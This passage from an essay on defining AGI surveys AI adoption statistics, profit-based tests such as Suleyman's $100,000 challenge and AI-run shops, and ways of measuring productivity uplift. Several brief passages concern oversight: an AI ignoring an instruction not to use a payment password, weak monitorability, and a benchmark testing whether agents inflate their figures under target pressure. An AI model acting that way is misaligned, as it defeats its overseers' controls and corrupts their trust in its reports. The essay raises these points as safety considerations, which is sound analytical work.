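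Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Morris and colleagues mainly about whether a system's grade of capability is a good guide to what happens next. Morris and colleagues write that competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades whatever the grade. Both sides think AGI should be defined by properties of the system, if it is defined at all.

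The speed of diffusion depends on learning as much as on law. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast it can spread. Cotra asks what happens if better models can apply what they learned in fields where data is plentiful to fields where it is scarce. A travel-booking system, for example, would then need much less practice at booking travel. If models can do this, a rise in general capability would speed up diffusion, and a capability threshold would predict effects better than Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

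### How far use lags behind

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's table of the official figures, 17.3% of firms with employees used AI in some business function in mid-November 2025. The share was 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% at the start of October. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. That is quicker than "decades" suggests, though a firm needs to use AI in only one function to be counted.

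Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use it within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June matched (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses extra Census questions from the winter of 2025–26, gives an expected rate of 22% within six months, very close to the actual rate by July. Diffusion has so far looked gradual and rather orderly, even as the models improved quickly.

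AI use has also grown unevenly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. About 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail.

Other counts differ so much that it's hard to give a single rate of use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Inc. Russia (2026) reports payments by more than 85,000 US companies that use the financial platform Ramp. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey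 of people who had taken the bank's small-business course. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) summarises figures from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Willison (2026) averaged the Census results by size of firm in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

| Who the figure covers | What counts as using AI | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in OECD countries | any use by the firm | 2025 | 20.3% | Kommersant |
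| US firms, weighted by number of employees | any business function | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | any business function | six surveys to Oct 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Individuals in the US | generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| US companies on Ramp | paying for an AI service | Oct 2026 | 56.8% | Inc. Russia |
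| Firms in four countries | an executive reports active use | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Goldman Sachs course alumni | the business uses AI | Aug 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

Some of the spread comes from who answered, since Ramp's customers and Goldman's alumni are not typical firms. The wording of the question matters just as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", then changed this to "any of its business functions". Under the old question the rate reached only about 10%. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, describes two businesses that use AI differently, one that needs it to make what it sells and another that has only automated its customer service.

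A threshold based on use would inherit these problems. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in late 2025, from answers to the old question, that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. If the threshold for AGI had been 12%, it would have been reached and then lost. In October 2026 the Census Bureau reworded the question again, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the change, and the "yes" share rose to 25.0% in the following survey.

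Much of the use is also shallow. In the winter survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The median company on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, and the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of the Goldman alumni had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

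Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports a similar pattern in a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. An October 2026 revision, with nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, put the gain in productivity growth at about 0.2% a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article that also promotes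 a training course.

These surveys show that AI use is widespread but light, and that its effects lag behind its use. None of them records how many of a firm's tasks AI could have done, so they don't measure the gap between capability and use. A firm that doesn't use AI may face a legal obstacle, or it may have tried the tools and found them inadequate. The Census Bureau has begun asking businesses why they don't use AI, and the answers should help distinguish these cases.

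### An AI that can do 80% of a job and may do 10%

Suppose an insurer divides a claims handler's job into 50 tasks. In trials on old claims, an AI does 40 of them, or 80%, as well as a skilled handler. The insurer lets it do only five, or 10%, such as transcribing calls and looking up policies. Of the other 35, the law reserves 15 for a named human, the insurer's lawyers have blocked 12 because they fear liability, and eight need a payment system that nobody has connected to the AI. Suppose the figures are similar across most office jobs, so the AI is clearly general.

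Morris and colleagues would judge the system by the 80%. They left the pass mark open, so it would be a competent AGI if the mark were 75% but not if it were 90%. Under a deployment-based definition that required, say, half of the tasks, the system is far from AGI at 10%. If parliament repealed the rule about named humans and the lawyers dropped their objections, the AI would be doing 32 tasks, or 64%, and would become AGI with no change to the system itself. An expensive mistake could then reduce its use to 10% again, and it would no longer count as AGI.

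Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust both figures. The 80% comes from old claims with known answers, where no customer was trying to mislead the AI, and only real use would show whether it holds up. The job would also change, because handlers would move to work the AI does badly or to tasks that don't exist yet.

A regulator learns little from either verdict but needs both numbers. Complaints and wrongful refusals come from the five tasks the AI does now, while the 80% indicates which decisions insurers will soon ask to hand over. The deployment-based verdict is flawed for her because her own rule helps keep use low, so the system would be more likely to count as AGI only after she had relaxed it. She should also care about who produces the numbers. Aguilera Briones wants any definition that serves as a public standard to come with an audit of who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies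 it and who may revise it. Here the insurer decides how many tasks to permit, and if the developer runs the trials, both numbers come from interested parties.

The employer's costs this year depend on the 10%, and an announcement of AGI would not change them. The reasons behind the gap are more useful to him than its size. He can get the payment system connected within months and negotiate with his own insurer over liability, but he can only wait for the law. He might also want to run a trial on live claims, with a handler checking every result, before relying on the 80%.

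The safety researcher should start from the 80%, because a permission limits an AI only as far as it is enforced. She can treat payments as out of reach for now if the AI has no password for the payment system, but if it has the password and an instruction not to use it, she has to plan for the instruction failing. Someone who stole the model would face neither limit. The distinction between capability and power helps her here because it prompts her to ask what each restriction consists of. But people can keep an AI's power small at any level of capability only if their controls work, and Astra's weaker monitorability is a reason not to take that for granted. For advance warning, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want systems that detect when AI has begun to improve itself without limit, which they think could happen well before AGI or long after it.

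## Can economic results serve as the test?

The insurer's 80% and 10% are both measured in tasks. Several well-known people in the industry would instead look at how much money an AI system has earned or how fast it has made an economy grow. This approach doesn't require agreement on a list of mental abilities, and a developer can't prepare a model for real customers by training it on last year's questions. But income has many causes besides the ability of whoever earns it. A large profit is good evidence of capability only if a less capable system would probably have failed to make it, and a loss is good evidence against capability only if a more capable system would probably have avoided it.

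### One system with $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* lists steps he had in mind, such as researching a business opportunity, generating blueprints for a product and finding a manufacturer.

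Suleyman wants to measure what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI, meaning programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. He presented ACI as a more achievable and meaningful goal than AGI, so even in his view a system that passed his test would not be AGI. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that the original Turing test shows nothing about what a system can do or whether it can plan. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he also predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. In January 2026 he was still watching for the milestone, and the version quoted in Agarwal (2026), *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, now includes the word "legally".

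"Make $1 million" could refer to sales, profit or the final bank balance. The Decoder describes the goal as a profit, while the 2026 version describes it as turning one sum into another. The difference matters because a shop could sell $1 million worth of goods and still lose its whole $100,000 stake.

Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test too, and suggested that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds might do well. Mutual funds don't multiply money tenfold in a few months, but a cruder strategy would sometimes work. Suppose an agent places fair bets until it has either $1 million or nothing. A fair bet doesn't change the average outcome, so if p is the chance of success:

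p × $1,000,000 = $100,000, which gives p = 10%

Ten such agents, each with its own stake, would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer who published only the successful run would appear to have passed the test with a program that only gambles. Publishing every run would solve most of this problem, because fair gambling would produce at least five successes in ten runs only about once in 600 attempts. Suleyman's agent has to sell products rather than place bets, but launching an unproven product also involves a lot of luck.

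A very capable system could also fail because a manufacturer delivers late or the platform bans automated sellers. If a thousand copies of it find the same gap in the market, they will undercut one another until little profit is left, and each will look less capable than it would have alone. Most people would fail too, so failure doesn't show that a system is below human level. Testing that would require giving experienced online sellers the same stake and deadline.

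### AI agents that have run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. The store lost money, and The Decoder reports that employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

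For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them customer-tracking software, and added machines in New York and London. It reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though it still sees a wide gap between "capable" and "completely robust". Because several things changed at once, it is unclear from the profits how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools.

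Andon Labs later opened shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. At Andon Market in San Francisco, it gave an AI agent called Luna a three-year lease, $100,000 (the same sum as in Suleyman's test) and an instruction to turn a profit. Within the shop's first two weeks, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired staff, but had also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, and early press reports put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. The AI employs people for the physical work it can't do (Fortune, 2026). Even if the shop made a profit, some of the credit would therefore belong to the staff, who might correct a bad manager's mistakes.

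Simulated businesses are less realistic, but researchers can give every model the same conditions and repeat the test. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) traces these tests to Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which a model manages one vending machine over about 2,000 messages and tends to lose coherence over time. Many models still struggle to stay in business. In *RetailBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept a simulated shop going for the full 180 days, Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130, and the rest lasted 58 to 73. These were each model's best runs, so typical results were presumably worse. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the highest sales volume, so which did better depends on the measure used.

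*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had models run a cross-border shop, buying from suppliers and selling to customers over a long period. Even the best model did substantially worse than strategies designed by people. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 20 vending machines to manage for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

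The result in *AutoVend* counts against profit as a test of general intelligence. The rule-based program can only manage stock, yet it earned more than most of the language models, which can also write essays and computer code. The program may owe part of its lead to regular patterns in the simulation that a real market wouldn't have, but the comparison shows that making money in a narrow business can require little generality. Shi and colleagues also found that dividing returns by the cost of running each model changed the models' ranking. Suleyman's test would need the same correction, since an agent that spends $2 million on computing to earn $1 million has lost money.

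Earnings also depend on competitors. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind, but each agent's income depended partly on how well the others negotiated. Sugiura and colleagues also tested whether agents under pressure to meet targets would inflate their figures, because such targets often lead to accounting fraud in human firms. That risk is a good reason for Suleyman's added word "legally", and it means somebody has to audit the accounts before accepting a result.

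### One person with a billion-dollar company

In early 2024 Altman told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. According to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, he said that such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI". It would be an obvious test for an empowerment-based definition of AGI, because a person using AI would have achieved the result, though Altman didn't offer it as a definition.

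The best-known claimed case is Medvi, an American telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs online. On 2 April 2026 the New York Times profiled its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and reported that Medvi was heading for $1.8 billion in sales that year with two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother Elliot. Buntz (2026) examined the company in more detail in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*. The count of two employees leaves out most of the people who do Medvi's work.

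| Work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Management | Matthew and Elliot Gallagher |
| Building the business | Matthew Gallagher with AI tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Midjourney and Runway, plus contract engineers |
| Customer service | an AI chatbot |
| Account management | contractors |
| Doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance | two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health |
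| Advertising | affiliates, who are paid to bring in customers, account for "maybe 30%" |

It is also unclear whether Medvi is a billion-dollar company. That phrase usually refers to a company's value, and the $1.8 billion is projected sales. eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business* gives revenue of $401 million in 2025 and a net profit margin of 16.2%, which comes to about $65 million in profit. To be worth $1 billion, Medvi would have to sell for about 15 times that profit. Buyers pay such prices for companies they expect to keep growing, but there are reasons to doubt that Medvi's profits will last.

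Medvi sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. US law generally forbids pharmacies to copy approved drugs, with exceptions, such as during a shortage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the shortages of the two main weight-loss drugs over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the mixtures were no longer copies. On 1 April 2026 the FDA said that such a mixture may still be a copy unless a prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. If regulators enforce that strictly, Medvi could lose much of its business without any change in the AI it uses.

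The company's marketing has drawn the most criticism:

- In February 2026 the FDA warned Medvi about a website that misleadingly suggested that the company compounded the drugs itself and implied that the agency had approved or evaluated them. Medvi replied that the site belonged to an affiliate and that it had never received a letter, although the letter is addressed to "MEDVi, LLC".
- On 3 April Buntz found more than 5,000 active Facebook ads for Medvi, many of them from apparently invented doctors, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher said that the company tries to take down such ads when affiliates run them.
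- Gallagher acknowledged that Medvi's first site used before-and-after photos of other people with the faces swapped by AI. The Times reported that the company had stopped doing this, which Futurism disputes.
- A class action in California accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam. It claims $1,000 for each illegal email and at least 100,000 recipients. If the plaintiffs won in full, the damages would be at least $100 million, more than the company's estimated profit for 2025.

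Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* goes a little too far in concluding that the story doesn't hold up under scrutiny. The Times examined Medvi's accounts to verify its revenue and profits, and Gallagher started the company with $20,000 and very few staff. AI probably saved him from hiring some writers, designers and programmers. But some of that saving may have come from making misleading advertisements more cheaply, and the chatbot caused problems by inventing drug prices and products that Medvi didn't sell.

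Nobody has measured how much smaller Medvi would have been without AI, which is the important question. Demand for weight-loss drugs was huge, and they were easy to obtain online. WUSF's *Telehealth companies keep exposing customers' medical data. What should they do?* (2026) describes a study of nearly 50 telehealth companies selling these drugs, fewer than a third of which required a live consultation with a doctor. In another lawsuit, in which Medvi is not a defendant, the plaintiff describes Medvi as one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts running on OpenLoop's infrastructure. Any of them could have bought the same AI subscriptions. AI may therefore explain why Medvi needed so few employees, but it doesn't easily explain its high sales.

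PYMNTS compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, a publicly traded competitor with 2,442 employees and a profit margin of 5.5%. The comparison overstates the effect of AI because Medvi's headcount excludes the people at other companies who treat its patients and ship its drugs. A fair comparison would include the hours worked by contractors and suppliers. It would also need a baseline, such as a similar storefront that outsources the same work but uses little AI.

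Even a clear case of one person building a huge company with AI would be weak evidence of what AI does for most people. Founders started more than 3 million American businesses in half a year, so a one-in-a-million stroke of luck would happen to about three of them. One enormous success could therefore occur even if the typical founder gained nothing from AI. AI could also greatly increase what everyone can do without producing any huge one-person companies. If anyone could set up a company like Medvi in a weekend, thousands of people would, and competition would keep each company small.

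### An AI that builds a billion-dollar firm

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when an AI would be able to do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman called this a "ridiculous definition perhaps" of AGI and asked whether it was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

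His explanation was more modest. Fridman had said a billion, Huang pointed out, "and you didn't say forever". He suggested that an AI agent might create a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. Two billion such payments would bring in $1 billion, but that is again a measure of sales, and a business about to close would hardly be worth that much. Huang gave no actual example. He argued that many early internet websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent can build today, and said he couldn't have predicted which of them would succeed.

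That unpredictability is a problem for the test, because if success depends on an idea happening to catch on, a hit shows mainly that somebody launched enough apps. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so he seems to believe that AI can have a lucky hit but can't meet Fridman's original condition of doing Huang's job.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition, partly because a successful business may not need the full range of human mental skills. In other respects the test is too hard, because very few people have founded a billion-dollar company, and most of the cleverest have not. An AI would be at a further disadvantage, because companies need investors, contracts and licences, and a human would probably have to supply the legal identity behind them. If that human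 also brought money and a famous name, it would be hard to decide how much of the success was the AI's.

Huang has a commercial interest in saying that AGI has arrived. Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train and run AI models, and the belief that AGI is here encourages them to buy more. Kahn thinks Huang knew what headlines his answer would generate. When Huang announced AGI again in September, he dropped even the billion-dollar criterion.

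The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital has a looser definition. Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and concludes that AGI is already here, in the form of agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Sequoia calls the definition functional rather than technical because it depends on whether the AI gets things done. Figuring things out requires background knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until something works. Sequoia thinks coding agents have recently gained the last of these.

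Sequoia illustrates the idea with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent starts by searching job titles, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have real followings online, and looks for signs that they might want to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email.

Sequoia's recruiting story describes useful work well, but it stops before the economic result. A founder would judge a recruiter by whether the candidate accepted the job and did it well. Sequoia also suggests hiring as a test for AGI, since it expects that people will soon be able to "hire" an agent. But businesses also pay for accounting software, so a willing customer shows that a product is useful without showing much about how general it is.

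Sequoia concedes that agents still fail, sometimes by confidently taking the wrong approach, and estimates that they can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. It expects them to manage a full day of an expert's work by 2028. Its conclusion that AGI is here rests partly on its expectations for the next few years. Sequoia is open about its point of view ("We are investors") and urges founders to build products around agents. As a venture capital firm, it makes money when such companies grow, so it benefits if founders and customers believe that AGI is here.

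### Growth in the whole economy

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks companies shouldn't be the ones to announce AGI. In February 2025 he told the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself is "just nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%" (*Satya Nadella*). He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce that kind of growth. At 10% a year the world economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. In the same answer Nadella also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so 10% is a rough indication of scale.

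World economic growth is much harder to fake than a start-up's sales. A fraud moves money from one person to another without adding much to the world's output, and one lucky company is too small to matter. Individual countries have grown at around 10% a year without AI, notably China as it caught up with richer economies, but the world as a whole can't grow that way. Growth over short periods can still mislead. A world economy that shrank by 10% in a slump and fully recovered the next year would grow by 11% in that second year. Building data centres also adds to output before anyone has done anything useful with them. Nadella allows for this when he says that the growth "can't just be supply-side", meaning that customers have to get real value from the computing power. A sensible version of his benchmark would require several years of fast growth, much of it outside the AI industry.

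The bigger problem is that slow adoption could keep a highly capable AI from producing 10% growth for a long time, or for ever. Nadella illustrated the delay with forecasting at multinationals before personal computers, when they collected people's numbers by fax and interoffice memo. Offices had to reorganise that process before computers could speed it up. Electricity shortages and work that requires human hands could also hold growth back. Growth figures don't show which of the many AI systems in use produced the growth, so they can't settle whether any particular one is AGI.

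Nadella's company, Microsoft, stood to gain from a demanding benchmark. Kahn explains that it was OpenAI's preferred partner for selling models that fell short of AGI, under an agreement that reportedly came to define AGI by $100 billion in profits. The later OpenAI reached AGI, the longer that arrangement would last. Nadella's argument doesn't depend on his motives, though, and he applied the same standard to his own industry when he said the big winners would be the companies that use AI rather than the ones that sell it.

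"Transformative AI" is a similar idea that doesn't specify a growth rate. It means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. That effect could include political or military upheaval as well as faster growth, and it doesn't have to come from a single general system. Narrow programs that together automated farming, transport and manufacturing could be transformative even if none of them could hold a conversation. A system with full marks on every ability in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues would not be transformative if its developer never released it from the laboratory.

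People who mainly care about the consequences of AI therefore have a term that describes them directly, and they don't need to redefine AGI. The term is vague, however, because people can disagree about what size and speed of change would be "comparable to the industrial revolution". A growth rate would be more precise, but the choice of number matters a great deal. The industrial revolution inspired Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth a year, yet Britain's economy grew far more slowly than that during the period.

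## How could an increase in one person's capacity be measured?

Growth figures add everybody's output together, so they can't show how much AI does for one person. Uplift measures this more directly, as a ratio:

uplift = what a person achieves with AI ÷ what the same kind of person achieves without it

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, 2 means that the person achieves twice as much with it, and anything below 1 means that they would achieve more without it. The ratio is hard to determine because there are several ways to measure achievement, and nobody can observe the same person in the same week both with and without AI.

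### Speed, quantity, quality and value

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example works 40 hours a week and used to spend four of them on each of her ten firms. Three of those four were routine work, which the AI cuts to 18 minutes. Each firm now takes 78 minutes, so she has time for thirty firms. Suppose also that she misses a few more errors than before, and that she has cut her monthly fee from $500 to $350 per firm because her competitors have bought the same AI.

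| What she measures | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work per firm each week | 180 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 |
| Firms served | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Total monthly fees | $5,000 | $10,500 | 2.1 |
| Statements without errors | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |

A company selling the AI would probably advertise the 10, although it covers only the routine work. Her income has risen less than her output because lower prices pass part of the gain to her clients. Those clients may care most about the errors.

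Time savings are ambiguous too, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change. There are three ways to calculate the uplift:

- **Old tasks.** The original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33.
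- **New tasks.** If the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, the result is four documents and eight code changes. Without AI these would have taken 12 hours, so the uplift is 1.5.
- **Value.** If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the uplift in value always lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks if people divide their time in the best possible way and doing twice as much of every task doubles the value. The gap between the measures grows with the speed-up. When AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

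The new-task figure is least reliable for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two now uses an AI coding agent to make personal apps that would once have taken him months. His uplift on those tasks is enormous, but he had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth months of his time. Not every task people used to skip is trivial, though, because something can be very valuable and still not be worth ten years of one person's life.

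The wording of a survey question can change the answer. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their own uplift from AI. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for the value of their work, depending on which of three value questions they answered.

### Without what?

The uplift depends on the baseline. The bookkeeper's uplift was 3 compared with working alone, but only 1.5 compared with using ordinary accounting software. Her output with the AI can also be compared with the AI's output alone. If the AI could manage 25 firms acceptably by itself, the two together would do 1.2 times as much, which measures what she adds. As the AI improves, her uplift over working alone could keep rising while the ratio of 1.2 falls towards 1, at which point she adds nothing.

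*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared people alone, people with AI and AI alone on self-contained consulting and data-analysis tasks, and marked all the work against the same expert rubric. AI help improved people's marks on average. Models trained with more computing power earned higher marks by themselves, but people who used them did not produce better work than people who used weaker models, although they saved more time. Comparing only people with and without AI would have detected the improvement but not this limit on quality. People may have failed to recognise or use some of what the better models offered.

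A baseline also has to specify who the person is. In an exploratory study of its own staff, METR (2026) had an AI model read records of their sessions with a coding agent and estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced software engineer without the agent. The staff usually work on things they specialise in, so they would probably have been faster than that engineer, and the method overstates how much the AI helped.

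METR's survey described the baseline in two ways. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected the second question to produce higher numbers, because splitting work among several people adds overhead, but the answers didn't clearly show this.

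### Random assignment and self-reports

Asking people is easy, but they have to estimate something that never happened, such as how last month would have gone without AI. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The later survey also shows signs of overestimation. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier finding, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected.

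Comparing the output of AI users and non-users is also unreliable, because keen users may have been more productive to begin with, and people tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it best. Random assignment deals with both problems. In METR's second trial (2026), experienced developers described each task before starting it, and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally difficult, so a difference in average completion time is probably due to AI.

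The method works only if people accept the result of the draw. In the second trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some potential participants refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks and people that AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low.

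Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, instead of assigning task by task, would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit. But even more of them might refuse to take part, and the researchers would need more participants because developers differ so much. The more people depend on AI, the harder it is to find a fair comparison group, so the measurement is likely to fail in the cases where one would expect a large gain under an empowerment-based definition.

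### The limit set by the rest of the job

Even a perfect measurement on one task doesn't reveal how much faster the whole job gets. Suppose a piece of work takes one unit of time. A share p of it can be accelerated, and AI does that part s times as fast, so it now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new time gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

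In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up a computer by only a limited amount, because part of the work doesn't get faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to people working with AI agents, where the part that doesn't get faster is the judgement a new kind of task requires from a person.

| Share accelerated (p) | Speed-up on that share (s) | New time | Overall speed-up | Limit, however fast the AI |
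|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 | 5.3 | 10 |

As s becomes very large, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). An AI that helps with half of a job can therefore at most double the speed of the whole job, because the other half still takes as long as before. The first row is an illustration from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design. The third row is the bookkeeper, who spent three of the four hours per firm on routine work.

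In the formula, p is the share of working time that the accelerated tasks took before AI, which is hard to find out once everybody uses AI. It is easy to use their share of time with AI by mistake. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an AI that makes coding four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Putting p = 0.5 and s = 4 into the formula gives 1.6, but the correct answer is 2.5. Without AI, the day's coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so p is 16/20, or 0.8.

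The formula can be too optimistic. It assumes that AI creates no extra work, but somebody has to give the instructions and check the results. If checking adds 10% of the original time, the 1.8 in the second row becomes 1.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code with AI. Mistakes that the reviewer misses may also need repair later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this case and finds that AI can lower the average time per task while making very slow tasks more common. Those slow tasks can delay everything waiting behind them.

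However, the formula assumes a fixed list of work. In METR's example of the software engineer, it gives 1.33, the same as the uplift on old tasks, so it leaves out any value from choosing new ones. Liang mentions the classic reply to Amdahl, Gustafson's law, under which people with more computing power take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculated how much AI coding could increase the value of research at Anthropic. The company says that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. If coding is eight times as fast, Amdahl's formula gives an uplift of 1.8, and the uplift can't exceed 2 however fast coding becomes. If the value of research is instead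 the square root of code times other work, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The limit of 2 applies again if extra code is useless without an equal increase in other work.

The eightfold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Anthropic itself thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and AI may write longer code for the same function. When Kwa corrected for that and for smaller gains on high-stakes code, the uplift fell to between 1.8 and 2.1.

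The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. A person who works on something else while an agent runs doesn't lose the time it takes, and running several agents at once makes the times overlap further. The total time then depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. In METR's study of its own staff, the person with the largest time savings kept more than two main agents running on average, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. The study included only seven people, and METR notes that the extra tasks may have been worth less.

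### Measuring options in bits

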